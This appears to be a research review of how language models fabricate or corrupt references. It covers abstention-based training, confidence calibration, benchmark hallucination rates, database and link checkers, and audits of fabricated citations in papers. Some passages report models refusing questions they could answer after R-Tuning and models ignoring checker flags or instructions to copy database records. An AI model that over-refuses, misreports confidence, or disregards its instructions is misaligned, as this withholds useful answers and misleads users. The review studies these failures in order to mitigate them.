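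Compared with training for accuracy alone, the new reward lowered the share of correct answers by about four percentage points, both when the model had search results and when it answered from memory. It lowered the share of wrong answers by 20 points with search results and by 41 points from memory. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while the accuracy-trained version got nearly all of them wrong.

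Training a model to say "I don't know" can also make it decline questions it could answer. Wei and colleagues compared their method, TruthRL, with an older one, R-Tuning, which asks a model each training question many times and teaches it to reply "I don't know" if it never answers correctly. Llama originally solved 83.0% of a set of school mathematics problems. After R-Tuning it declined 91.3% of the problems, while after TruthRL it declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

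The +1, 0, −1 reward doesn't always work well. *KARL* (2026) describes runs in which the model abstained more and more early in training, until it abstained in every answer to a question. Those answers then all earned the same reward, so the algorithm had nothing to learn from and the model could not recover. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) explains this collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' case for penalizing errors. Wei and colleagues' results show that the collapse is avoidable, but a good scoring rule evidently doesn't guarantee that training will produce the behavior it rewards.

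### Choosing how cautious the model should be

A fixed penalty for errors teaches the model one level of caution, but a court filing may need more caution than a pub quiz. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a single model to follow any threshold stated in the prompt. They varied the threshold at random and set the penalty for errors to match. This didn't work, as the model abstained about equally often at every threshold, and too often even at a threshold of zero.

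*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the division by the standard deviation. In a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, the rewards are 0 and −1 at a threshold of 50%, and 0 and −9 at a threshold of 90%. After the algorithm subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, both pairs become +1 and −1. The larger penalty disappears, so training gives the model no incentive to be more careful at the higher threshold. Only groups that include correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference, and such groups were rare.

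He and colleagues therefore dropped the division. Without it, the penalty grows without limit as the threshold nears 100%, so a few questions with high thresholds can dominate the training. They solved this by gradually scaling down all the rewards for high thresholds during training. Scaling the reward and the penalty together leaves the break-even point unchanged.

Averaged over eight benchmarks, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions when the prompt set the threshold at 10%, and on about 49% when it set the threshold at 90%. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, but a user who asks for 90% still gets nearly twice as many errors as requested.

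The method worked least well on questions that most resemble recalling a reference. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the accuracy of the model's answers fell short of the requested level by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 after ordinary training. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, did no better relative to its baseline. Both models were penalized less for errors because they answered less often, but they were barely better at choosing which questions to answer. He and colleagues think that errors on such questions more often come from missing knowledge, whereas a model can more easily tell which mathematics problems it is likely to solve.

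### Asking for a confidence score

A model can also give an answer together with its confidence, and leave it to the user or another program to decide what to do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with the following reward, where q now stands for the confidence the model states:

reward = C − (q − C)²

C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is smallest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, a model that states 100% confidence loses 0.40 points on average, while one that states 60% loses 0.24. A model could avoid any loss by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, but it would score 0, whereas an answer with probability p of being right, stated with confidence p, scores p² on average. The model therefore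 does best by giving its most likely answer with an honest confidence score.

On questions about supplied passages, some of which lacked the necessary information, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. Wu and colleagues also had more success with stated confidence than with thresholds. Their 4-billion-parameter model, trained on mathematics, was about as well calibrated on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. This supports OpenAI's view that avoiding hallucinations does not require the intelligence of a larger model.

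### Why good calibration is not enough

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that the main obstacle to removing hallucinations by abstention is poor discrimination, meaning that models don't reliably give their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. They think developers have made models more factual mostly by teaching them more facts, and much less by improving their ability to distinguish what they know from what they don't.

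The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Yona and colleagues collected published values for factual questions and found that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Despite its excellent calibration, Damani and colleagues' model scored similarly, reaching 0.69 on the questions it had trained for and 0.68 on the unfamiliar ones.

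Yona and colleagues then simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at about 0.95. They found no method that had reached that level on such questions.

Their simulation probably overstates how many correct answers a model must lose when it abstains to avoid errors. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Pro eliminated two thirds of its errors and lost one seventh of its correct answers. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulated model had to eliminate four fifths of its errors, and removing the last ones sacrifices the most correct answers. But the experiment used real models and a very simple check, so better methods may well do more.

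Yona and colleagues propose that, instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model should give uncertain answers with a hedge that reflects its internal state. "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1987" would mean that the model might well give a different year if asked again. A model that abstained on a batch of answers with 60% confidence would discard the 60% that are right to avoid the rest, while a model that hedged would give all of them as possibilities. An honest hedge only has to reflect how consistently the model would give an answer, not whether the answer is true. Yona and colleagues accept that some errors would remain, since a model can be confident and wrong.

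People may ignore a model's hedges. Yona and colleagues consider a related objection, that users prefer decisive answers, and suggest marking only the doubtful part of a longer text, such as a date or a line of code. Kalai and colleagues note that in many applications it may be better to withhold a doubtful answer, particularly from people who disregard warnings. Because a hallucination is defined as a confident falsehood, a hedge can remove the hallucination without correcting the error. A reader can still copy a false date and leave out the "I think".

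### What the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience means

The best-known current comparison of how often models guess is *AA-Omniscience* (2025), published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The test has 6,000 difficult questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for abstaining, and the company scales the result to run from −100 to 100. In November 2025, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones.

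The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which has an unusual denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. According to *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right at its highest reasoning setting and had a net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 20. Out of 1,000 questions, that means 570 right answers, about 370 wrong ones, and about 60 that it declined or only partly answered. The hallucination rate is therefore about 370/430, or 86%, close to the published 85.53% for the next-highest setting.

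About 39% of the answers GPT-5.5 gave were wrong (370 of 940). Its 86% hallucination rate is the share of questions it answered wrongly, rather than declined, among those it didn't answer correctly. A model with 99 right answers, one wrong answer and no abstentions would have a hallucination rate of 100%, while one with no right answers, four wrong answers and 96 abstentions would have a rate of 4%.

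The net score and the hallucination rate determine the other figures. If N is the net score and H the hallucination rate, both written as fractions, the accuracy is (N + H)/(1 + H). The table uses this formula where the accuracy is not published alongside those two figures. Its last three rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as it stood on 1 November 2026.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
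|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | at most 48% | 2% to 4% | at least 50% | 4% | at most 46 |

Scores from the two versions are not comparable, because for version 1.1 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Developers could have trained their models on the 600 questions the company made public. But across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, so such training doesn't seem to have inflated the results.

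The figures for Gemini 4 Argon are limits rather than measurements. It had the lowest hallucination rate, but its net score was not among the top three. If Artificial Analysis ranked it on net score, it scored at most 46, which means it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. That is at least ten percentage points fewer than Gemini 4 Carbon, while its errors were at most three points fewer. The test does not show how a model would have answered if forced to, so some of the gap may be due to Argon having less knowledge.

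Carbon's result is more encouraging. Its share of correct answers was nine points lower than Claude Fable 5.1's, but its share of wrong answers was 17 points lower. If the two models have about the same knowledge, Carbon withheld roughly one in seven of the correct answers it could have given and made less than a quarter as many errors as Fable. That is a far better trade-off than Yona and colleagues' simulation would suggest. About one in 14 of the answers Carbon gave was still wrong.

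### What this means for references

A model that abstains well on short questions may not do so when a user asks for references. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate of any model. In Naser's audit, where the prompts required references, the same model had the highest rate at the stricter cut-off. The two rates also have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable.

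A model may also have learned only some parts of a reference. If it withholds the whole reference because of a doubtful page number, the reader loses a correct title. It could avoid this without giving a corrupted reference by leaving out only the doubtful part, but GPT-4.1 was allowed to do so in Niimi's experiment and still corrupted most of its references. Wu and colleagues trained their model to flag individual uncertain steps in a solution, and it gained much less from this than from declining whole answers.

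A hedged reference such as "There may be a paper on this by Miller, from around 2015" gives a user who is looking for something to read a reasonable starting point for a search. It is useless in a bibliography or a court filing, where the cited work must be known to exist.

How much a user loses when a model abstains depends on how easily they can check its answers. If they cannot check, 22 wrong answers among 90 are a serious problem, and a model that declines more often may be worth the correct answers it withholds. A user who can check quickly is worse off with the cautious model, because it withholds good leads along with bad ones. This also follows from the formula t = L/(1 + L). If a program can look up each reference and discard the invented ones before anyone reads them, an invented reference does almost no harm, so L and the threshold t are both close to zero. The model should then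 suggest every paper it can.

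## Looking references up and checking that they exist

A system can catch most invented references by looking each one up in a database, and it can repair most garbled ones by copying the database's record. The language model still has to pick the right paper. Ordinary software can do the copying and checking, and systems that leave those jobs to it get the best results.

### The procedure

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to cite Goodfellow's 2014 paper "Generative adversarial nets". A careful system goes through five steps:

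1. It searches the web or a bibliographic database for the paper.
2. It picks a result and notes an identifier, such as the DOI, a permanent code that publishers register for an article.
3. It uses the identifier to fetch the paper's record from a database, and copies the authors, year, journal and other details from there instead of having the model write them.
4. It compares the record's title and authors with those in the request.
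5. If they match, it puts the database's details into the reference. If they don't match, or there is no record, it searches again, deletes the reference or hands it to a person.

A program that checks a finished bibliography does much the same, but it first has to extract the titles and names from the text.

A model with a search tool doesn't always use it. Of about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave users of LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots, in March and April 2025, 15.6% had no record of a visit to any website. The share was 34% for Google's Gemini models and 24% for OpenAI's GPT-4o models. These percentages don't measure how often models skip looking up a reference, because some of the questions were about games or creative writing and may not have needed a search, and the companies' logs may be incomplete. But a developer who wants every reference looked up evidently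 can't let the model decide whether to search.

A system that does search can still choose the wrong paper, or find the right one and get its details wrong. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien measured both problems in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*. He took 104 papers from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and described them as a hurried author might, for example as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then had to produce the full references in one of three ways: using web search alone, searching DBLP and writing the reference itself, or searching DBLP and passing the paper's identifier to a program that copied the record straight into a file. The table gives averages over three runs.

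| Outcome | Web search only | DBLP, model writes the reference | DBLP, program copies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Right paper, details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced unfamiliar names with more common ones, turning Ma'mon Abu Hammad into Manal Abu Hammad, and made up page numbers it couldn't find. When it had the DBLP record, it introduced no wrong details but omitted some from more than a third of the references, often the DOI, volume or page numbers. Having a program copy the record eliminated both the wrong details and the omissions. The program also fetched each record as soon as the model picked a paper, so the model had to retain the identifier only briefly, and it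 reported an error if the identifier didn't work.

Copying can't help when the model has picked the wrong paper, which happened in 15% to 19% of cases with every method. Szeider blames vague descriptions such as "Chaki ieee25", which could mean several papers. In ordinary use, a chatbot could ask the user which one they want. The other results somewhat overstate how well using the database works, because Szeider drew all the papers from DBLP, so each had a record there.

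### What models with search get right

Most users who want a reference can at least name the paper. Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch tested this easier case in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, published in April 2026. They chose 931 papers from artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, in three tiers:

- 393 popular papers from 2010 to 2022, among the most cited in their fields
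- 347 papers from 2015 to 2025 that had few citations for the journal or conference where they appeared, typically seven or fewer
- 191 papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them too new for the models to have seen in training

Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors. For each paper, they gave the models the title and first author, with web search switched on, and asked for a reference in BibTeX, a file format for bibliographies. They scored up to nine fields in each reference: type of publication, authors, title, year, journal or conference, volume, issue number, pages and DOI.

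The models got 83.6% of the fields right. They left out 10.1%, got 3.5% partly right, made up 1.8%, and took 1.0% from another paper. Only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field, which is low for anyone who wants to paste a reference into a manuscript. If each of the roughly eight scorable fields in a reference had an independent 83.6% chance of being right, only about 23% of references would be free of errors, so the errors evidently cluster in certain references.

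Every request named a real paper, so the experiment mainly measures corrupted references rather than how often models invent papers. The scoring of authors was lenient. An author field counted as correct if the first author's surname was right, and the request had already supplied that surname. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname, the share of correct author fields fell from 90.7% to 79.6%, partly because models cut author lists short and partly because names are written in different ways. The scoring of titles was strict. Small differences counted as errors, and they account for most of the title errors.

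The results depended heavily on the tier. Each cell gives the share of correct fields, followed by the share of fully correct references:

| Papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Correct fields, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 91.7% / 60.3% | 93.4% / 68.2% | 93.1% / 64.1% | 92.7% |
| Little cited | 81.4% / 42.7% | 77.8% / 49.0% | 86.8% / 49.6% | 82.0% |
| Recent | 56.9% / 23.0% | 54.7% / 28.8% | 83.4% / 39.3% | 65.0% |

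The share of correct fields was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Page numbers had the largest drop, from 93.2% correct to 41.4%. All three models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so skipped searches can't explain the difference. GPT-5 skipped the search for about one in eight popular papers and still got 85% of the fields right when it relied on memory.

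Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models depend heavily on memory even when they can search. They say a model often finds the right paper but then reconstructs the reference from memory instead of copying it from the page. This would explain why references to well-known papers are the most accurate. The pattern is hard to confirm, though, because the companies' search tools don't show whether a model copied a detail or recalled it.

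Rao and Callison-Burch attribute part of the fall to search engines that had not yet indexed the newest papers. GPT-5's training data end in October 2024, so it could not have memorized any of the recent papers on artificial intelligence, yet it got 59.7% of the fields right for those from 2025 and only 34.6% for those from 2026. Gemini, which uses Google Search, lost only 9.7 points between popular and recent papers, while Claude lost 38.7. A better search tool therefore seems able to make up for most of what a model can't remember.

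### Wrong papers and wrong details

Errors cluster because models fail in two ways. Sometimes a model returns the reference for another paper. GPT-5, for example, had to cite a 2016 paper by Yamashita, "Impact of relapse site on oncological outcomes after radical nephroureterectomy". It returned "Clinical implications of intravesical recurrence after radical nephroureterectomy", another 2016 paper by Yamashita on the same cancer, published in a different journal. The volume, issue and page numbers also belonged to the wrong paper, so a reader would find nothing suspicious in the reference itself.

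In the other pattern, the model cites the right paper but gets one or two details wrong. Gemini cited a well-known 2012 conference paper by Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec with the correct title, authors, year and venue, but gave the pages as 539–547 when they are 548–556. It got the length right, at nine pages, but placed the paper exactly nine pages too early.

The two patterns produce different combinations of errors. When the first author was wrong, the title was also wrong 71% of the time and the year 74% of the time, which suggests a switch to another paper. The author was wrong in only 33% of the references with a wrong title, since most title errors are small slips in wording or formatting. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore suggest that quickly comparing author, venue and year is enough to catch a switched paper. In Yamashita's case the author and year match, so only the venue reveals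 the switch.

Of the 1,372 references with an error, 895 had one or two wrong fields. Only 14 met the definition of a switched paper, which required at least three fields traceable to another work. The remaining 463 had three or more errors of mixed kinds. The count of 14 may be too low, because the volume, issue and pages in the Yamashita reference were scored as made up, although they belong to the paper that GPT-5 cited by mistake. The mixed cases could include other switched papers for the same reason.

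### Correcting references against a database

To repair these errors, Rao and Callison-Burch wrote a small program called clibib. Given a DOI or other identifier, it requests the paper's record from the server behind Zotero, a free reference manager. If that server returns nothing, clibib tries CrossRef, a database in which publishers register their articles. The lookup doesn't use a language model, so the same DOI always leads to the same record.

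They connected the program to the models in two ways. In the combined version, GPT-5 or Claude had to search the web, find the paper's identifier, call clibib, interpret the result and write the reference within three rounds of tool use. Gemini couldn't be tested this way because Google's software didn't allow its search to be combined with an outside tool. In the separate version, the model wrote its reference first. Software then fetched the database record and gave the model both, with instructions to use the database's details if the titles matched and otherwise to leave its reference unchanged.

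| Model | Correct fields, search only | With lookup combined | With lookup separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% |

The separate version raised the share of fully correct references from 50.9% to 78.3% across the three models. It corrected 52.3% of the wrong fields and introduced errors into 0.8% of the right ones, compared with 43.4% and 4.8% for the combined version. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that a model does better when it only compares two entries than when it searches and revises at the same time.

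The comparison doesn't fully isolate that effect. In the separate version, the software looked up each paper by the web address or DOI stored in the test set, so it started from the right paper. In the combined version, the model had to find the identifier, and if it had confused two papers, it would look up the wrong one. This probably explains much of GPT-5's improvement on fields taken from another paper, from 15.1% corrected in the combined version to 57.1% in the separate one. The combined version also rewrote each reference from scratch, so some of the fields it "spoiled" may reflect normal variation between two runs of a model. A user who has only a title should expect a smaller benefit than the increase from 50.9% to 78.3%.

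More than a fifth of the references had an error even with the identifier supplied. Some papers had no usable record, and the models didn't always follow instructions. Claude was told to take the database's values, but it filled in only 32.2% of its missing fields in the separate version, compared with 42.6% in the combined one. This is a reason to have a program copy the database's record instead of the model, as Szeider's does.

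A program that overwrites references must check that it has the right record. Before passing a record to the model, the software in the separate version counts the words that the two titles share, leaving out very common words, and divides by the number of distinct words in the two titles combined. It accepts the record if the result is at least 0.3. Yamashita's two titles share only "radical" and "nephroureterectomy" out of 11 distinct words, so they score 0.18 and the software would reject the wrong record. But Goodfellow's "Generative adversarial nets" and his later "Generative adversarial networks" share two words out of four, so they score 0.5 and the software would accept one in place of the other. In Rao and Callison-Burch's system, the model compares the titles again and may detect the difference. A program working without a model would need a stricter threshold and should also compare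 the year.

The improvement may also be overstated, because Rao and Callison-Burch built their answer key largely from the same Zotero server that clibib uses. They repeated the analysis on the three research areas where they had also consulted DBLP or PubMed, a medical database. The gain in correct fields was slightly larger there, at 9.8 points compared with 8.0 overall, which is somewhat reassuring.

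### Links to pages that never existed

Chatbots that search the web usually cite links instead of formal references. The model could avoid making up links by copying them from its search results. Rao, Callison-Burch and Eric Wong examined these links in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, also from April 2026.

They tried to open every link, and looked up the ones that failed in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy meant that the page had once existed and the link was merely out of date. They classed links with no archived copy as hallucinated, though some of these may have led to real pages that the archive never saved.

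Ten models answered 100 research questions, and between 3.0% and 13.3% of their links were hallucinated, depending on the model. Including outdated links, 5.4% to 18.5% did not work. The models, such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now several generations old. Google's deep research agent, a program that runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest hallucination rate and cited an average of 113 links per question. OpenAI's equivalent cited 41 links per question and had a hallucination rate of 3.5%, so long reports don't have to contain many invented links.

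Four of OpenAI's ordinary search models produced around 110 broken links between them, and the archive had no copy of any. A model that copied its links from search results would sometimes cite a page that had since disappeared, as Claude and OpenAI's deep research agent did. None of the four models' broken links were of this kind, which suggests that the models wrote at least some of their links from memory, although they had search results. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch couldn't confirm this without access to the companies' systems. They propose that developers let a model cite only pages that it has visited.

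The researchers also collected 168,021 links from three newer models' answers to questions in 32 fields. About 8.2% of the links didn't work, with rates ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. These figures are less informative about hallucination because they include outdated links. The links also came from the search records that accompany each answer, so many of the failures may be dead pages that were still in a search engine's index.

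### Giving models a link checker

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch put their two tests into an 83-line program called urlhealth. It reports a link as live if the page opens. If the server replies that the page doesn't exist, the program reports the link as dead if the archive has a copy and as likely hallucinated if it doesn't. Any other result, such as the server blocking the program, counts as unknown.

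Three models, all since superseded, answered 435 questions with access to the program. They could check their links and replace the bad ones before giving a final answer.

| Model | Non-resolving links without the checker | Non-resolving links with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 26-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 79-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6.4-fold |

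Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch report two figures for GPT-5.1 that seem to describe different sets of links. The 0.6% that fail to resolve are a share of the links in its final answers, whereas the 1.8% that are likely hallucinated are a share of all 4,829 links it proposed while working, including those it later dropped. Both figures can't describe the same set, because hallucinated links are by definition non-resolving. On this reading, GPT-5.1 proposed around 87 links that the checker flagged as likely hallucinated, and removed most of them before giving its final answers. The paper doesn't say this, but it is the most natural way to reconcile the numbers.

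The rates below 1% also leave out the links that the checker couldn't classify. These made up 10.3% of Gemini's links, 19.7% of GPT-5.1's and 20.2% of Claude's. Many led to academic publishers, whose sites often block automated visitors. The researchers sampled 600 unclassified links from an earlier run without the checker and opened them in a real browser. About 32% opened the page, 57% led to a paywall or another barrier, and 11% were dead.

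If the same proportions hold for the links that remained after checking, the checker missed dead links amounting to about 2% of GPT-5.1's links, more than three times the 0.6% it reported. The true figure could be higher, because although a barrier shows that the website is running, a publisher that blocks all automated visitors may block them at invented addresses as well as real ones. For journal articles, checking the DOI or title in a database would be safer than relying on the link.

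The checker also depends on the model to act on its reports. In a preliminary test, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano called the checker as instructed but kept proposing links that had already been flagged. After up to 14 rounds of checking, 48 hallucinated links remained, and 7.5% of the links in the model's final answers did not work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch solved this by switching to the larger GPT-5.1. A developer could also have ordinary software delete every link classed as likely hallucinated before the user sees the answer, which would work however weak the model is.

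### Checking legal citations

Citations to American court decisions are well suited to existence checks. For instance, "276 F.3d 659" refers to the case that begins on page 659 of volume 276 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, a set of law reports. A program can look up that page and check whether the case there has the name given in the citation. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) describes a checker from Princeton University that does this and also tries to verify quotations and page numbers. The checker uses GPT-5 as an agent that can search legal databases and the web repeatedly before reaching a verdict.

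The test used 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, with errors planted in half of them. It also included 300 statements by language models about what courts had decided. The agent found 100% of the citations to non-existent cases and 97.1% of those that combined one case's name with another's numbers. Over all types of error, it found 82.8%. Wrong page references lowered the average most. The agent found only 18.2% of them, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. The overall figure also includes altered quotations and misstated rulings, for which the agent has to read the decision itself.

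The perfect score on non-existent cases comes from a fairly easy test. The researchers created these citations by changing the volume, page or series to something implausible, such as volume 446 of a series of California reports. A chatbot is more likely to invent a plausible number, which may well belong to another real case. The checker would then have to detect that the name is wrong. The 97.1% may therefore be a better guide to how it would handle invented cases in practice.

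The accompanying paper, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), gives a slightly higher overall figure of 84.4%. It also gives a score that takes false alarms into account, which is much lower. The 84.4% is the checker's recall, or the share of bad citations that it flags. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

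GPT-5 had an F1 score of 55.0% and a recall of 84.4%. If both figures cover the same set of citations, its precision was about 41%, so roughly six in ten flags were counted as false alarms. A few of those flags may have been justified, since the agent also found more than ten mistakes in the original briefs. One brief cited volume 216 of the *Federal Reporter* for a case that is in volume 276.

The agent needed an average of 15.3 steps for each excerpt, largely because it has to read as well as look things up. Checking only that a reference exists takes far less work. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) presents a program that checks the references in a scientific paper within seconds, offline, on an ordinary laptop.

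### Why most flags can be false

False alarms are a problem even for a checker that catches every fabricated reference. Suppose a bibliography has 40 references, 2 of them fabricated. The checker flags both, but it also wrongly flags 10% of the 38 real ones, or about 4. About two thirds of its flags are then false alarms.

This happens because real references greatly outnumber fabricated ones. If p is the share of references that are fabricated, r the share of these that the checker catches, and f the share of real references that it wrongly flags, then:

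share of flags that are false = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + rp)

With p = 5%, r = 100% and f = 10%, as in the example, 66% of the flags are false. If half of the 40 references were fabricated, the same checker would raise 20 correct flags and 2 false ones, so only 9% would be false. If 2 were fabricated but the checker wrongly flagged only 1% of real references, 16% of its flags would be false. The checker's accuracy therefore matters less for raw chatbot output, where fabrication is common, than for finished papers. Xu and colleagues confirmed only 0.03% of the references in conference papers as invalid. At that rate, even if a checker wrongly flagged only 1% of real references, 97% of its flags would be false.

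A high catch rate alone is weak evidence that a checker is usable. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a program flagged 94 of 100 known hallucinated references from NeurIPS 2025 papers. The test included no genuine references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100. The paper acknowledges this and calls testing on a mix of real and fabricated references the most important next step.

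Many false alarms occur because a program misreads a reference before looking it up. A title may run over two lines of a PDF, or the program may take part of the journal's name for the title, and the search then finds nothing. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) searched for millions of references in two large databases. After excluding items that weren't academic works, the researchers could not match 2.33% of references. Extracting the titles more carefully reduced this to 1.54%, so about a third of the apparent failures were software errors. The researchers also treat the steady share of unmatched references up to late 2022, before chatbots were widely used, as their method's error rate.

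In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five available checkers on documents with hallucinated references. They found the checkers useful as an early warning, but limited by extraction errors, incomplete records, gaps in the databases and inconsistent results. They recommend tools that consult several sources.

A program that checks several databases can accept a reference if any of them lists it, or only if all of them do. Accepting a reference found in any database raises fewer false alarms, since a real paper is less likely to be missing from all of them. But one bad entry is then enough for a fabricated reference to pass, such as the Google Scholar listing for the non-existent article on tampered hardware. Requiring a listing in every database stops more fabrications but also rejects more real papers. A sensible compromise is to accept a reference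 when its title, authors and year match a publisher's record, and to treat a listing based only on other papers' citations as unconfirmed.

How a system handles flagged references matters as much as how it flags them. In the example with 40 references, a program that deleted every flagged item would remove two fabricated works and about four real ones. This may be acceptable for a chatbot suggesting further reading, since it can search for replacements. Someone writing a paper needs those four real references, but can look up the six flagged ones by hand much faster than all 40.

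## Why fabricated references still reach papers and courts

The share of published papers that contain a fabricated reference rose severalfold between 2023 and early 2026, and lawyers still cite invented cases in court filings, even though a program can find most fabricated references by looking them up. This can happen even while models improve, because far more people now get references from chatbots and many never check that the works exist.

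### Four audits of published papers

The largest audit is *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, which researchers at Cornell and other universities released in May 2026. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University published two more, the first in *The Lancet* in May 2026 and the second that October in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, who also wrote HalluCiteChecker, carried out the fourth, which covers three conferences on language processing.

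| Audit | What the researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM hallucinations in the wild* | 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, 2020 to 2025 | an estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 |
| Columbia, medicine | 97.1 million references in 2.5 million papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers |
| Columbia, science and engineering | 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers, January 2023 to March 2026 | 1,135 references flagged as fabricated in 619 papers |
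| Language-processing conferences | papers from 2024 and 2025 | nearly 300 papers with at least one hallucinated reference |

The Cornell researchers measured how far the share of cited titles they could not find, even in Google Scholar, had risen above the steady level it held before late 2022. They attribute the excess to language models, but did not try to decide which individual references were invented. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, which hosts preprints in physics, mathematics and computing; 0.21% on the biology server bioRxiv; 1.91% on the social science server SSRN; and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of medical journal articles.

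That came to about 12,700 hallucinated references in August 2025. The researchers assumed the trend would continue until December, and so estimated 146,932 for the year. Almost two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where they examined a random tenth of the papers and evidently scaled up the result.

This method cancels out ordinary human errors, provided that people make them as often as before. But if authors now cite more works that the databases don't list, the method counts the extra ones as hallucinations too. Even a small change would matter, because 1.54% of all references were still unmatched before the Google Scholar search, which is several times the excess in three of the four archives.

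CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes how Topaz's team checked each reference. Their program used the reference's identifier to fetch a record and compared that record with the details in the paper. If the two disagreed, the program filtered out harmless differences, such as shortened titles, and then searched four databases for the cited work. If it found the work, the authors had cited a real paper with the wrong identifier, and the team counted this as a reference error. If no database listed the work, the team counted the reference as fabricated.

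In a blind check of 500 entries by three reviewers, about 9% of the program's "fabricated" verdicts were wrong (91% precision). The check could not show how many fabrications the program missed, according to the letter in *The Lancet*, as quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. The reviewers agreed only moderately, so even careful reviewers can differ on whether a reference is fabricated.

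The team found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 medical papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. The share of papers affected therefore rose about tenfold. The twelvefold increase that news reports often mention is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers.

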